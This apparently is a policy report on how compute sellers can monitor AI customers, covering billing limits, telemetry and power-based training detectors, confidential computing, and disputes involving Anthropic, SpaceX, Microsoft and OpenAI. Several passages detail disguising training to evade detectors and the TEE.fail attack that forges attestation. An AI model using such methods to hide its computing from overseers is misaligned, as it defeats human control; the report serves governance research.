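Sellers already store most of this information for billing, so keeping records takes little extra effort. Verifying what customers say takes more work, because the seller has to analyse the records and follow up on any discrepancies.

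### Signals a seller can observe

| Signal | What the seller can learn | What it can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chips reserved and hours used | The most computing the customer could have done | Whether the chips were busy, and with what |
| Power draw | When the chips are busy, and often a rhythm typical of training | Which model is running, or its purpose |
| Traffic between machines | Which machines are working on the same job | What the model is learning |
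| Traffic in and out of the site | Whether the machines serve outside users, and when large files leave | The content of encrypted messages |
| Chip counters | How hard each chip's processor and memory are working | The customer's code, data and weights |

These signals are more useful together. If 20,000 linked chips draw steady power for two months and exchange little data with the internet, the customer is probably training a large model. If their power use rises each morning and falls at night, with constant traffic in and out, the customer is probably using them to answer users' requests.

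In interviews, six commercial sellers told Heim and colleagues that companies often already collect such data to make their services run better. A customer can hardly falsify the bill, but it can change its power use, network traffic and chip activity by running its work less efficiently.

The form of rental affects which signals the seller can trust. In a managed cloud, the seller's software can read the chip counters directly. When the customer rents bare machines, they could feed false readings to any monitoring program, so the seller has to rely on equipment the customer doesn't control, such as electricity meters and network switches.

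### The limit that billing records set

Billing records give an upper limit on the computing a customer could have done:

operations = chips × peak speed × time × share of peak speed reached

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 H100s would take about 29 days to do 10²⁶ operations. The AI executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025 had required developers to report training runs above that size.

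A seller that wants to rule out a training run of 10²⁶ operations shouldn't assume the chips ran at 40% of full speed, because the customer may have done better. An H100 also works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which some developers use in training. Even at full 8-bit speed, which no real training run reaches, 100,000 H100s would need almost six days, so a customer that rented them for only five days can't have completed the run on them.

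| Rental | Operations at 40% of 16-bit speed | Operations at full 8-bit speed | Enough for a run of 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s for 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 10,000 H100s for 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Very unlikely |
| 100,000 H100s for 29 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Anthropic's first SpaceX lease (about 550,000 H100-equivalents) for 180 days | 3.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | Yes, many times over |

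The limit is most useful for clearing small and medium customers of suspicion, but it rules out very little for a customer as large as Anthropic. In 180 days, Anthropic could have used SpaceX's chips for 34 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each, for one much larger run, or only for answering Claude's users.

Billing records also can't show what a customer trained. Training a model to forecast the weather could take as many chips, for as many days, as training one to write malware. A customer could adapt a powerful, openly published model to a harmful purpose with a tiny fraction of the computing power its developer used.

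A developer could also avoid notice by doing half of a training run with one seller and half with another. Heim and colleagues therefore want sellers to record how fast a customer can compute, as well as how much computing it does in total. A seller could then tell that a customer with a cluster of 100,000 H100s has enough capacity for 10²⁶ operations in about a month, even if the customer leaves after two weeks.

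They also argue that splitting a training run among sellers gets harder at the frontier, because a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If a government set its threshold just above existing models, a developer would need more than ten sellers to stay below it at each one, and few companies have clusters of that size.

### Telling training from inference

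Rules on AI development often apply to training but not to inference, and a compute seller can't use billing records to distinguish them. It can use other signals, because during training the chips repeatedly process a batch of data, exchange their results and update the weights, whereas inference doesn't update the weights.

Heim and colleagues expected that sellers could recognise a large training run by its tens of thousands of chips, constant activity, regular internal traffic and few outside connections. They cited classifiers that had sorted AI jobs by type with 95% accuracy, using data from an MIT computing cluster. But they warned that researchers had mostly run those jobs themselves, on a few kinds of machine. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

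In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to decide whether a computing job was ML training. It used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They made 1,404 test runs on nine GPU models, and the classifier was right 98.2% of the time.

That accuracy still produces many false alarms when hidden training is rare. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of jobs that were not training. Suppose customers describe 1,000 jobs as inference, but ten are really training. The seller would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 30 correctly described jobs, so three in four flags would be wrong. The seller would have to ask questions about a flagged job before concluding that it was training.

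Rahman and Tajdari also ran five rounds of disguising training and then improving the classifier in response. It caught most disguises that were new to it, but its success rate fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest ones, which they had designed using knowledge of how an earlier version worked. It did better when training was spread over several GPUs, because communication between the chips revealed it. Their largest machines had only eight GPUs, so nobody knows how well the method would work on a cluster of 100,000.

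Some researchers argue that physics limits how well a customer can disguise training as inference. Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much energy as reading it in inference, because training also involves working out how to change the weights, which takes about twice as much computation as the reading. This difference is a limited safeguard because the seller usually doesn't know how much text the customer processed. A site that uses three times as much energy might have three times as many users.

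A customer that controls the software could also forge the chip's readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and measuring the current 10 million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of job. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training was distinguishable mainly because the chip's power draw dipped briefly while it updated the weights.

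They then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise with a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that looked for the dip in power raised the fourth figure to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would be expensive for a customer spending $100 million on a training run. But the experiment used a single chip, and fitting a probe to each of the about 225,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 would be a very large job.

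*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes detecting large training runs with a single power meter that covers a whole site or rack and has to take only two readings a second. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, and power falls during each communication phase. This rhythm speeds up and slows down as chips heat up or fail, so the researchers track it with a method also used in sonar to follow a drifting tone. In five-minute samples, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and raised false alarms in 1% of samples without a large run.

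A day contains 288 five-minute samples, so a 1% rate would still mean about three false alarms a day at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues instead judged each day's samples together, aiming for one false alarm per thousand honest sites. The best disguise they found, training with deliberately irregular steps, hid 73% of the five-minute samples, but the method still caught 87% of such runs within a day. In a small experiment, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93%.

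All the power readings in the study were simulated, because real measurements from large sites are secret. The study's own model of inference has not been checked against a real data centre. The meter detects a regular rhythm in power use rather than training itself, so some kinds of bulk inference could trigger it.

The simulated site differed from one with several tenants because a single training run used 90% of the peak power of its AI work. At Colossus II, a single meter at the entrance would detect Grok's training regardless of what Anthropic was doing there, so each tenant's section would need its own meter.

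This research makes it likely that a seller could spot a large training run that nobody had tried to hide, and that hiding one would be expensive. But the distinction between training a model and running it may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers now get better results by giving a finished model more computing power while it answers, and that small amounts of further training have become more powerful. Reinforcement learning mixes the two, because the model writes many answers and then learns from their scores. Even if sellers could classify every job correctly, a rule that covers only training would miss some of the computing that makes models more capable.

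### Who watches the users

A company that sells access to a model can see much more than one that sells only computing power, because every request and response passes through its software. It can screen a request before the model answers, check the answer before sending it, and look for suspicious patterns across an account. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes their aims as making the model harder to use for catastrophic harm and protecting its weights from theft.

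When Anthropic runs Claude on SpaceX's chips, it buys raw compute and sells access to the model. If a user asks Claude for help with a weapon, the request reaches the data centre encrypted, and Anthropic's software decrypts it, screens it and either answers or refuses it. SpaceX's meters register only a tiny amount of extra work, mixed in with the work from many other requests. In practice, only Anthropic can notice the request, whatever the contract says about responsibility.

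SpaceX could ask Anthropic to describe its safeguards before they sign a lease and to report serious incidents afterwards, but it would have few ways to check the answers. When Amazon sells Claude through Bedrock, Amazon and Anthropic have to agree on who does the screening, because Amazon holds the customer's account but Anthropic knows the model best.

When a customer rents a few GPUs and runs an openly published model on them, there may be no one checking for misuse. The model's developer never sees the requests, the seller doesn't read them, and the customer may be the person misusing the model. Power and network traffic readings don't help, because they look much the same whether the model is generating a fraudulent email or an honest one.

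### The risk to a tenant's weights

The owner of a machine can open it, attach equipment to it and change who has access to it. A rival who copied Claude's weights would get the result of a training run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Anthropic might not notice, because its own copy would still be there. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit network connection can carry in under 15 minutes.

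Even if the seller is honest, a thief might bribe one of its technicians or break into its network. The seller usually looks after guards, locks, firmware and the network, while the customer protects its own software and accounts. Heim and colleagues judged that good practice on both sides would stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not a well-funded group of experts, such as one backed by a state.

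### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is a way to keep data and weights unreadable to the machine's owner while a chip is using them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on one current Nvidia system, which an Intel processor controls:

1. The processor starts the tenant's software in a part of memory that it encrypts. The owner's staff and software never hold the keys.
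2. The GPUs start in a confidential mode. The system encrypts the data that passes between the processor and the GPUs, and between one GPU and another.
3. The processor makes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that leads back to the manufacturer. The GPU provides a signed report of its own. This step is called attestation.
4. The tenant checks the signatures from a distance and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it meant to run.
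5. If everything matches, the GPU releases the keys for the session, and the tenant can safely send the key that unlocks its weights. If someone has altered the software, the fingerprint is different and the tenant keeps its key.

Published descriptions disagree about how well this protects the GPU's memory. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), an H100 leaves both its memory and its links to other H100s unencrypted, while the newer B100 encrypts both. No cloud company offered the B100 in confidential mode at the time, so the claim about the B100 was untested. According to *CloakLM* (2026), both generations keep weights unencrypted in memory and only control which programs may read them, because encrypting every memory access would slow the chip too much.

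The difference matters little against a remote hacker, who would have to get past the access controls either way, but it matters more against an owner who can take the machine to a laboratory. If the older chips have the weaker protection, Colossus 1 is a poor place to store secret weights, because many of its GPUs are H100s and H200s.

Academic researchers with physical access to a server have also defeated the processor's part of the system. Their attack, TEE.fail, published in October 2025, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between the processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys, which would let an attacker make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. Intel and AMD don't claim that their technology resists this kind of physical attack, but it is the kind a dishonest compute seller could most easily carry out.

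Tenants must also trust the company that made the chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes confidential cloud services as essentially joint products of a hardware maker and a cloud company. SpaceX's chips come from a separate company, Nvidia, so Anthropic could rely on Nvidia's signature to check on SpaceX. A lab that rented TPUs from Google would gain less from a signature if Google controlled the signing key.

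Confidential computing is easier to use for inference than for training, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes full-scale training inside a protected environment as often impractical, though it refers to the processor-based kind that older data centres offer. Anthropic's work at SpaceX is mainly inference, so it is one of the easier cases. SpaceX's public summary of the contract doesn't mention confidential computing.

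### The 2025 dispute over Anthropic's suppliers

In November 2025, on the day Microsoft announced that it would host Claude, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic was probably violating version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a set of voluntary commitments. In that policy, Anthropic had promised that models under its ASL-3 security standard would be highly protected against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams.

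Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could each have such a team. Habryka reasoned that Claude was available in so many of their regions that its weights had to be in many ordinary data centres, and that on a senior executive's order the team could get physical access to a machine and extract the weights without much difficulty. Anthropic had helped write a paper on protecting models during inference, and Habryka noted that most of the paper's recommendations were not yet standard practice in data centres.

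Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He didn't say whether those protections would stop the cloud companies themselves. According to Habryka, Clinton later told him that a change Anthropic had made in May addressed the objection.

Anthropic made that change on 14 May 2025, shortly before it first released a model under the standard. It excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers it promised to resist, and called this a minor revision. The policy defined them as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. A second respondent from Anthropic argued that people at a cloud supplier could count as insiders, citing the US cybersecurity agency's definition of an insider threat.

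Habryka replied that nearly everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the broad reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while ordinary readers would expect 50 to 100. The Anthropic respondent doubted that thousands of people at the suppliers had authorised access to weights. Habryka pointed out that the policy referred to access to the systems that process the weights, and many more people might have that access.

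The policy's wording favors Habryka's reading. It listed corporate espionage teams as attackers and "internal employees" as a separate group, and few readers would guess that the second group included an executive at Google. But a broad reading of "internal employees" is possible, and if Anthropic always meant it that way, it didn't break its policy. In that case, the promise was much weaker than it appeared, because it didn't cover the companies with the easiest access to the weights.

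The two sides also disagreed about how great the danger was. The Anthropic respondent doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, and was more worried about terrorists. Habryka put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would think a theft worth the risk within a year at about 6%. These were personal guesses, and he didn't claim that any theft had taken place. He also didn't consider Anthropic's choice very reckless. Anthropic (2026) released a third version of the policy in February.

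The argument applies at least as well to SpaceX, which was not part of this dispute. Unlike Amazon and Google, SpaceX gets only rent from Anthropic, and its engineers would know how to use Claude's weights to improve Grok. But stealing the weights would be a serious crime, and SpaceX could lose its computing customers over it.

### Confidentiality and oversight

A tenant that hides its work from a seller because the two compete also keeps the seller from seeing dangerous work it might have stopped. If investigators suspected a tenant of training a model for cyberattacks, a court could order the seller to copy the memory of ordinary rented machines. If the tenant used confidential computing, the seller could hand over only encrypted data, though it could still switch the machines off.

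The loss to everyday oversight is smaller, because sellers already promise not to look at customers' data. Confidential computing doesn't hide the bill, the electricity use or the amount of network traffic, so a seller can still calculate the training-size limit and probably recognise an undisguised training run. The seller does lose some detail, because Nvidia turns off an H100's performance counters in confidential mode to stop attackers from using them to work out what the chip is doing.

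Detailed power readings carry a similar risk. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct the design of AI models and even some of their weights. A probe that takes 10 million readings a second is therefore dangerous if a rival controls it. The two readings a second that Kimpson and colleagues need should reveal much less, which is a good reason to prefer a slow meter when the compute seller competes with its customer.

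### Ways to have both

An overseer could learn from a signed usage report how much of each kind of work a chip had done, without seeing the work itself. Rahman and Tajdari say this would require the chip to take its readings in a place the operator can't tamper with, sign them with a key built into the hardware, and include a fresh code each time so that nobody can resend an old report. The system must also prove that it is running the approved classifier, since an operator could otherwise install one that labels everything as inference.

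A signature proves where a report came from but doesn't make the classifier more accurate. If a customer disguised its training well enough, the overseer would receive a genuine report that wrongly classified it as inference. Nobody yet offers the whole system on large clusters. A more ambitious design called FlexHEG might let a chip prove that it had not done forbidden work, but it is still at an early stage, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

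Confidential computing could support oversight. Attestation proves which program ran on a machine, so a tenant could prove that it ran a particular safety test on its model, and what the result was, without handing over the weights. The tenant might also be able to prove that it didn't train the model on certain data. Heim and colleagues consider these methods promising but unproven in everyday use.

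Protecting all the computing may not be necessary. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* proposes a system for a different purpose, proving that a developer trained a model in a way that protects people's privacy. A small protected environment holds the model and the checking program, while ordinary GPUs do the heavy calculations. The protected environment then repeats a random sample of those calculations to check the GPUs' work. If the operator cheats on 500 steps and the environment repeats 1% of all steps, it has a better than 99% chance of catching at least one. If the operator cheats on only ten, the chance is about 10%. Spot checks therefore suit rules that someone could break only by cheating on many steps.

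An independent auditor could check customers' identities without revealing their plans to the seller, and it could also monitor the work itself. It would install its own meters and receive the billing records and signed reports. This would add cost, since Gargiulo and Kulp expect that an outside probe would need continuous monitoring on site. It would also put another group of people, the auditor's staff, near the weights.

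An auditor is also useful when the seller and its customer are too close. Heim and colleagues warn that a cloud company with a stake in a lab has a strong incentive to join it in false reporting, because both gain from the lab's progress. They suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and, eventually, rules that limit ties between the two companies.

Billing records and electricity meters that take infrequent readings are the best place to start, since they need no new chips and reveal little about a tenant's methods. Signed reports could follow if manufacturers build the hardware to produce them. Heim and colleagues would apply the same checks to companies that use their own chips. This matters most at a site like Colossus II, where nobody outside SpaceX would be checking the training of Grok if an auditor metered only Anthropic's machines in the same data centre.

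## Who can stop a customer, and who answers for harm

Suppose a criminal uses an AI programming app to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. He then uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The app sends his requests to a frontier lab's model. The lab runs the model on a cloud company's machines, and the cloud company leases the chips from an investment fund. The table shows what the app's developer, the lab, the cloud company and the fund could each have noticed and done.

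| Link in the chain | What it could notice | What it could stop | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Everything | The attack | Guilty of a crime and liable for the damage |
| Application company | His requests, account and payments | His account | Liable if it was careless, depending on local law |
| Model developer | His requests, and similar ones through other apps | A single answer, his requests, the app's access or the whole model | Liable if careless; also has duties under laws on frontier AI |
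| Cloud operator | The lab's total use of the machines, and complaints from outsiders | The lab's machines, with every user on them | Rarely liable unless it knew of the attack and helped |
| Chip owner | Almost nothing | The lease, if the cloud company breaks its terms | Almost never liable |

The lab that developed the model can stop the criminal most precisely. The cloud operator would have to switch off the lab's machines, which would cut off thousands of innocent users and might not stop him, because a lab with several suppliers could answer his next request from another data centre.

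If the criminal instead runs an openly published model on eight rented GPUs, the cloud operator is the only company that can stop him. It will probably learn of the attack from outsiders, such as the hospital's investigators, who may trace the traffic to one of its internet addresses and complain.

A specific complaint also changes the operator's legal position. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by letting the group behind it use their services. The companies knew the group used them but had not consciously taken part in the attack. A cloud company could make the same defence, but it would be weaker if the company kept serving a customer after learning exactly what the customer was doing. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting company loses its protection from liability for a customer's illegal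 content if it knows about the content and doesn't act quickly.

### Duties follow the model

The new laws on frontier AI put their main duties on the company that develops the model, wherever the model runs. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties begin once a developer's yearly revenue passes $500 million. The developer must publish its safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It can owe up to $1 million per violation. A company that only rents out the machines has none of these duties, even if all the training happens in its building.

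New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also applies to large developers and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois' SB 315 appears to follow the same approach. As the developer of Grok, SpaceX almost certainly has duties under such laws, but renting chips to Anthropic doesn't give it duties for Claude.

These laws would do little to help the hospital. SB 53 mainly covers catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The hospital would have to rely on criminal law and ordinary lawsuits.

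The EU's AI Act applies to a developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, even if the company and its machines are in the United States. If Anthropic serves a French customer from a data center in Memphis, Anthropic is the responsible provider. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but the Act gives it no equivalent power over the company that rents out the chips.

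Some of the Act's duties still reach the seller indirectly. Developers of the most powerful models must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Anthropic can't secure SpaceX's facilities itself, so it has to require SpaceX to do so by contract. Companies that supply tools or services for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, must also agree in writing to give the system's provider the information it needs. It is unclear whether computing power alone counts as such a service.

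Lawsuits over defective products may also fall mainly on developers. A revised EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product can claim from its maker without proving carelessness. A seller of raw compute would not normally count as the maker of a customer's model.

Older laws apply to sellers directly. Sellers must obey court orders, sanctions and export controls, and American online services must report child sexual abuse material once they know about it, though they don't have to search for it. None of these laws requires sellers to supervise their customers' activities in general.

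### What a seller's contract lets it do

A seller may be able to stop a customer even when no law requires it to. Amazon's standard cloud agreement lets it suspend a customer immediately if the customer's use creates a security risk or could make Amazon liable. In January 2021, Amazon used its contract to suspend Parler, a social network, with about a day's notice, after weeks of complaints about posts that encouraged violence. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler was offline for about a month until it found another host. Parler's case shows that a long notice period gives a customer little protection if the seller has a separate right to suspend.

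Sellers of model access can also withdraw models quickly for ordinary business reasons. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reports that in May 2026 xAI gave customers less than two weeks' notice that it was retiring eight models. One customer complained that he had just spent time and money moving to one of them. But he could buy access to a different model within minutes, whereas a lab that loses a data centre has to find another.

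### Musk's claim that SpaceX can take its chips back

When SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would supply AI companies that took the right steps to make their AI good for humanity. He added that the company reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity."

No public contract term supports this. *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that the companies' press release contained no such right and that it was unclear whether the contract did. The later filings don't mention one either, but the contract is secret and could still contain it.

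Without such a right, Musk had less power than he claimed, because ending the contract in the ordinary way takes 90 days' notice, which would be far too slow in an emergency. SpaceX controls the power supply and could switch the machines off, but Anthropic could then sue for breach of contract.

Musk also didn't define harm to humanity, or say who would judge it or whether Anthropic could respond. Willison presumed that Musk would decide for himself, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Three months before the deal, Musk had called the company "evil", but he said he approved the lease after spending time with its senior staff. Gene Munster, an investor Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years and thought Musk was a bigger uncertainty than the wording of any clause.

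At the end of May, Musk wrote that SpaceX might need the chips back for commercial reasons and promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp", according to The Next Web. An orderly exit makes sense if SpaceX wants the chips for Grok, but not in an emergency in which Claude is harming people.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft is the clearest recent example of a cloud company acting against a customer on ethical grounds. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

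Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military earlier that year and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It had also admitted that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers. After the August report it hired a law firm to investigate. The investigators used Microsoft's business records, including accounts, emails and other internal documents, and didn't read the unit's data. They found evidence that supported parts of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

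On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It kept supplying other services, including cybersecurity. Microsoft could therefore restrict a small part of a large account without opening the customer's files, but it knew where to look only because journalists had told it.

Microsoft's decision to stop taking part may not have ended the surveillance, because a customer with another supplier could carry on. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, weeks before Microsoft acted, and that it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

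Microsoft had no obvious commercial reason to act, since the unit wasn't a competitor and acting meant giving up revenue. But it had a reputation to protect, and some of its employees had been protesting for months. Microsoft may still have acted for ethical reasons, but a less publicised customer might have escaped attention.

### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI's dispute with Cursor is harder to classify because the companies compete. On 28 August 2026, soon after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, a programming tool, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying the tool with models on 12 November. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would obey its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed.

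OpenAI had some evidence for its distrust. It had accused Twitter of breaking their contract after Musk bought the social network, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX now owns Twitter and xAI. But OpenAI didn't accuse Cursor of a new violation. Shah and Kalia (2026) reported that the change of owner gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel. OpenAI therefore had a reason to give notice in August even if it was still willing to negotiate.

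OpenAI also sells Codex, which competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) interpreted the withdrawal as OpenAI using access to its models as a competitive weapon. IDC pointed out that programmers could still use OpenAI's models inside Cursor by buying access from OpenAI themselves. If OpenAI had thought the models too dangerous for Cursor's users, it would have had to block this too. Its concern was evidently what SpaceX might do with the models, such as training Grok on their answers.

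OpenAI did not carry out the cut-off. It extended Cursor's access on 12 November and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. By then SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build. The agreement gives more developers access to OpenAI's Astra models and strengthens the rules on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their output, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Neither company published those rules or the price.

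Clubic, citing TechCrunch, says OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before its share offering, and SpaceX may have hoped to win OpenAI as a data-centre customer. Neither explanation has been confirmed. Better rules on the use of OpenAI's output could alone explain why it changed its mind. Even so, OpenAI went from refusing to supply SpaceX to supplying it more widely in a little over three months, so the threat of a cut-off was probably partly a bargaining tactic.

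Anthropic had behaved similarly a year earlier. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the programming tool Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan gave an openly commercial reason, saying it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI.

An outsider can test a supplier's stated reason for cutting off a customer by checking whether it treats customers that don't compete with it the same way, and whether it stops only the dangerous use. Microsoft passes the second test, since it disabled particular services and left the rest running. OpenAI planned to withdraw every model from Cursor, regardless of how programmers were using them. A company that wanted to hurt a rival could still pass both tests if it timed the cutoff well, so the supplier's own explanation is never enough to establish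 its motive.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

A government can also put pressure on a company through its business partners. In early 2026 Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department (now also called the Department of War). Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

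On 27 February, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that they would drop Anthropic as a government supplier. Hegseth wrote on X that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which together supplied most of Anthropic's computing power, all did business with the military. If Hegseth's statement had become a binding order, each would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

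The formal decision of 3 March was much narrower. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and his department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days. Contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The ban didn't require cloud companies to stop renting chips to Anthropic, because that isn't a use of Claude. Amazon, Google and Microsoft said they would keep offering Claude to customers outside defence work. SpaceX, also a large military contractor, signed its first lease with Anthropic two months later.

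Cloud companies still have to keep Claude out of their own defence contracts. According to National Law Review, this can be difficult when a contractor uses the same accounting system or programming tools throughout the company, and some contractors will probably drop Anthropic's products entirely. The ban could therefore affect sales for a company like Microsoft, which sells Claude as well as hosting it, even though it does not restrict chip rental.

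Government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, so the company could afford to lose the Pentagon's business. Losing its cloud suppliers would have been far worse. Mint also reports that SpaceX told its investors that good relations with government agencies were critical to its business. An official who wanted to harm Anthropic might therefore do more damage by pressuring SpaceX than by cancelling Anthropic's contracts. No one has reported an official doing this.

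### What the courts have decided

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had made it under two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under the first law. That law covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found that a company enforcing its contract in good faith was not an adversary. She also granted a permanent injunction, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026).

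The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, even without bad intent. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The court also rejected Anthropic's claim that the government was punishing it for its public statements on AI safety.

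Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress had passed the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the majority had given contractors a choice between accepting the defence secretary's demands and being officially labelled a security threat.

Henderson's reading fits the surrounding words better, since "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious changes. The department's practical worry was reasonable, because a military that depends on a model needs to know what the model will refuse to do. But the department could have bought from another company instead. It didn't need to stop its contractors from using Claude too, unless it feared that Claude's refusals would affect their work.

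In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic, pointing out that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before he issued the formal finding meant to justify it (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

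The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018. The ban under the second law remains in force until the court agrees to a rehearing.

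The September ruling could also affect companies that sell computing power. National Law Review warns that the government could now treat a software supplier as a risk merely because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The same reasoning would cover a cloud company that can suspend customers for harmful use. If SpaceX has the power Musk described, and the Pentagon came to rely on a model running on its chips, the government could exclude SpaceX because of that power. This would penalize SpaceX for being able to stop dangerous customers, even if the government wants sellers to stop them.

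In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a state official may not coerce private companies into cutting ties with an organisation in order to punish its speech. If officials pressed a cloud company to drop a lab because of the lab's opinions, either the cloud company or the lab might rely on that case. Both would have to prove coercion, which is difficult if the pressure consists of a private phone call to a company that hopes to win more government contracts.

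The government can also restrict a developer's models directly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted worldwide exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic disabled both for all its customers to ensure compliance. Mint reports that the department later lifted the restrictions. No cloud company had to switch off a machine. If a developer obeys the law, restricting a model directly stops it faster and more precisely than cutting off the developer's computing power.

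### Should sellers be enforcers?

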